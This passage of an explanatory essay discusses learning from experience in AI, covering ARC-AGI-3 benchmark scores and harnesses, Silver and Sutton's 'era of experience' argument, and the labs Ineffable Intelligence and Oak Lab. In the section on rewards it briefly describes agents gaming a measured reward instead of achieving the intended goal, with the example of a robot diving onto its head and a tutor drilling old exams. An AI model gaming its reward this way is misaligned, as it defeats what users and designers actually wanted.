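Under stronger assumptions, the number of attempts needed can depend on the coverage of each token instead of the whole answer. A language model can return to any unfinished answer and continue from there, which is in effect a local reset. If it could also tell whether each token was right before writing the next, an answer of 20 tokens, each with a 50 per cent chance of being right, would take only 40 attempts on average, the same as random pressing in the lock with a save file. For most questions, nobody can score an unfinished answer that reliably.

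The lower bound also does not rule out gradual progress. A model that cannot solve a hard problem may first learn from easier ones, which can raise its chance of solving the hard one. Similarly, the lock becomes much easier to open if every correct press earns a point.

### ARC-AGI-3

Systems with a great deal of prior knowledge can now explore unfamiliar games efficiently, and the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark measures how efficiently. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026 and maintains it. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the agent sees one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells, the actions available and its progress through the levels. Depending on the game, it can move in four directions, click on a cell or undo. It isn't told what the objects are, what its actions do to them or what completes a level.

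The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number that first-time human players took. According to *VISTA* (2026), which tests a method for these games, a completed level earns full credit if the agent matches the human number, up to 115 per cent if it uses fewer actions and partial credit if it uses more. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count more. Exploratory actions count too, so the score depends on how many actions the agent uses to explore as well as whether it completes the level.

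Directed exploration without pre-training did well on an earlier preview of six games. The program in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) records the screens it has seen and the actions it has tried, then goes to the nearest untried action. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels and beat agents based on leading language models. But the preview ranked entries by completed levels, using the number of actions only to break ties, and the final evaluation allowed up to 96,000 steps per game. A program that succeeds by trying nearly everything would score much lower under the current scoring method.

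At the March launch, the best leading language model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's own paper. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's newest model, at a cost of $26,000. That test used the Standard *harness*, the software around a model that controls its memory and tools, which let the model choose which notes to keep. The model scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that used OpenAI's method of managing the model's memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports alongside this higher score that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and took 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average.

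The newest scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article published on 6 December in a small online outlet. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the special harness. A team called Tufa Labs won a separate competition with 72.56 per cent, using a program that can run offline.

An agent needs to remember what it has tried, which explains some of the large differences between harnesses. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved when two settings let it keep its previous reasoning and summarise older material instead of losing it. With these settings, it completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

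Some of the difficulty may also come from vision. *DiG-bench* (2026) presents text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games, in which humans no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. The text versions match the originals only approximately, because some of the original puzzles depend on the arrangement of objects in space.

These scores show that a pre-trained system can work out new rules with less trial and error than a person needs. They are weak evidence about learning from scratch, because the models had been trained on enormous amounts of human text and code before they played. That data may not have included a particular game, but it did cover keys, doors, mazes and puzzles. The human players had such knowledge too, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how many actions either group would need without that knowledge. The games are also closed and deterministic, and a mistake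 wastes only a few actions, whereas a mistake in the physical world can destroy a robot.

### The argument for an era of experience

David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that an agent's own experience will soon matter far more than human data. Their argument has six main premises:

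1. Useful human data is running out, and imitation alone cannot take a system beyond what people know.
2. Agents can generate better data by interacting with their environment, and this data improves as they do.
3. Agents should learn over one long stream of experience, acting in the world instead of mainly holding short conversations.
4. Rewards should come from the measured consequences of actions, because human judges put a ceiling on what an agent can discover.
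5. Agents should plan with models learned from experience and should not be limited to human ways of reasoning.
6. Today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a powerful enough foundation.

The main example of a system that started from human data is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, argues that pre-training gives reinforcement learning a useful starting point, and the coverage result explains why this may be necessary. Imitation alone may well have a ceiling, but an agent would not necessarily do better without it. Silver and Sutton partly agree, since they expect a small amount of human data to make a large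 amount of independent learning possible.

The coverage result also gives them some support. If an important discovery is so unlike anything people have written that the base model gives it almost no probability, sampling from that model will not find it in reasonable time.

Learning from interaction works well in mathematics because software can check proofs reliably, and a failed proof wastes only computing time. Most activities have no such checker. Patel also points out that a language model learns only about one bit of information from a single right-or-wrong result after an episode of tens of thousands of tokens. One bit is the maximum, reached only when success and failure are equally likely. An agent that presses at random in the 20-step lock and sees only whether the lock opened learns about 0.00002 bits per episode. This objection applies more to current methods than to Silver and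 Sutton's proposal, in which agents would learn from much richer signals along the way.

Silver and Sutton imagine a health assistant that follows a user's sleep and activity for months, or a science agent that works towards a new material for years. An agent that learns from yearly outcomes sees only ten in ten years, so it has to rely on intermediate signals that may not predict the final result. An unbroken stream of experience also lacks the resets that ordinary algorithms depend on. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act independently over long periods. They also accept that physical experience takes time, as in drug trials, but think this could make AI safer by slowing its self-improvement.

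A human judge who underrates an original idea will teach the agent to avoid it. Silver and Sutton would instead base rewards on measurements such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. But an agent can improve a measurement without achieving what it was supposed to measure, like the walking robot that learned to dive onto its head. A language tutor rewarded for exam results might drill its pupil on old exam papers.

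Silver and Sutton's solution is a reward function that combines many signals according to the user's goal and changes in response to the user's satisfaction. They argue that people could correct a bad reward step by step, before it did serious harm. That is plausible while the damage is small and reversible, but a correction is too late once the agent has entered a trap. Silver and Sutton also say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

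**Reasoning beyond human terms.** An agent trained on human thought from 300 years ago would have explained physics with Newton's mechanics, and only contact with the world could have shown it where that theory fails. This is a good argument for letting agents test what they inherit, but a weaker one for inheriting nothing, since Newton's mechanics saved later physicists an enormous amount of work and could still be corrected. Patel thinks the dispute over whether language models have a real "world model" is largely about words, and that it matters more whether their representations help them start learning from reality. Silver and Sutton add the drawback that systems that move away from human modes of thought may be harder to interpret.

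The past successes that Silver and Sutton list include backgammon, Go, StarCraft II and a robot hand manipulating a Rubik's cube. Almost all of these agents had a simulator and a precisely defined reward, and Silver and Sutton agree that this approach did not carry over from simulation to reality. They expect newer agents that can use computers and other tools to close the gap. Sutton has since sounded less confident about the technology. In 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas.

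### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton now work at separate companies, which disagree about where an agent's experience should come from. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, in London, wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all its own knowledge, from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital, says the agent will learn without pre-training or imitation, only from its own actions "in a world built to teach it". Ineffable plans to simulate these worlds.

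This requires a lot of computing power. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors through Google. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that by September the company was worth $5 billion and had hired six more "cofounders", some from Google DeepMind.

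Simulated practice is fast and cheap, but the agent can learn only what the designers chose to include in the simulation. Sutton rejects this approach. "The world is infinitely complex, and any simulation of it is like, microscopic," he said, as quoted in The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data*. He objects to artificially generated data in general, partly because nobody can generate data for other people's minds.

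He founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed, who also led the work on the joystick robots. They base their reasoning on what they call the *big world hypothesis*. Javed said in a 2023 talk that the world is often many orders of magnitude larger than the agent, according to the summary in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023). In that case, the agent could not store the best policy even with unlimited data.

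Suppose a robot can remember 100 of a building's 1,000 corridors. If it learns 100 and then stops learning, its memory covers 10 per cent of the building. If it works in one wing for a week at a time and keeps replacing old memories with new ones, its memory may cover nearly every corridor it currently needs. Continual learning therefore helps even when the building never changes. *The World Is Bigger!* presents a more formal version of this argument, in which the agent is part of the environment and, whatever its capacity, can never contain everything around it.

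Large networks that keep learning often lose old skills as they acquire new ones. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says this problem can be cured. Oak Lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that the agent would not store or replay past data. The joystick experiments were less strict, since their agent learned repeatedly from stored experience.

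In Sutton's design for such an agent, *The Oak Architecture*, the agent builds its own abstractions. A delivery robot might notice that being at the lift is a useful feature of its situation, set itself the task of getting there, and learn a policy for doing so. It would then learn how long the trip usually takes and where it ends, and use this to plan longer journeys without working out each step. Every part of the system keeps learning, and each weight has its own learning rate.

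Oak Lab's first published research concerns these learning rates. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, covers the company's launch and its first research post, which compares stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, with IDBD and a version for neural networks called NetworkIDBD. Sutton introduced IDBD in 1992 for simple linear predictions. If $x_i$ is an input, $w_i$ its weight and $\delta$ the error in the prediction, the method makes two updates:

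$$\beta_i\leftarrow\beta_i+\theta\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i,\qquad w_i\leftarrow w_i+e^{\beta_i}\,\delta\,x_i$$

Here $e^{\beta_i}$ is the learning rate for that weight, $\theta$ is a small constant, and $h_i$ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight. If successive errors change the weight in the same direction, its learning rate rises. If they change it in alternating directions, the rate falls. The system therefore learns quickly from informative inputs and very little from noise. Adjusting learning rates this way addresses one component of Oak Lab's plan, but it does not determine which unfamiliar action an agent should try.

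Neither company has committed to agents that start with nothing. Ineffable supplies the simulated worlds and whatever its designers build into them. Oak Lab supplies a learning rule and a procedure for forming abstractions. In their paper, Silver and Sutton also allow people to take part in an agent's education. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and some of that experience is with people.
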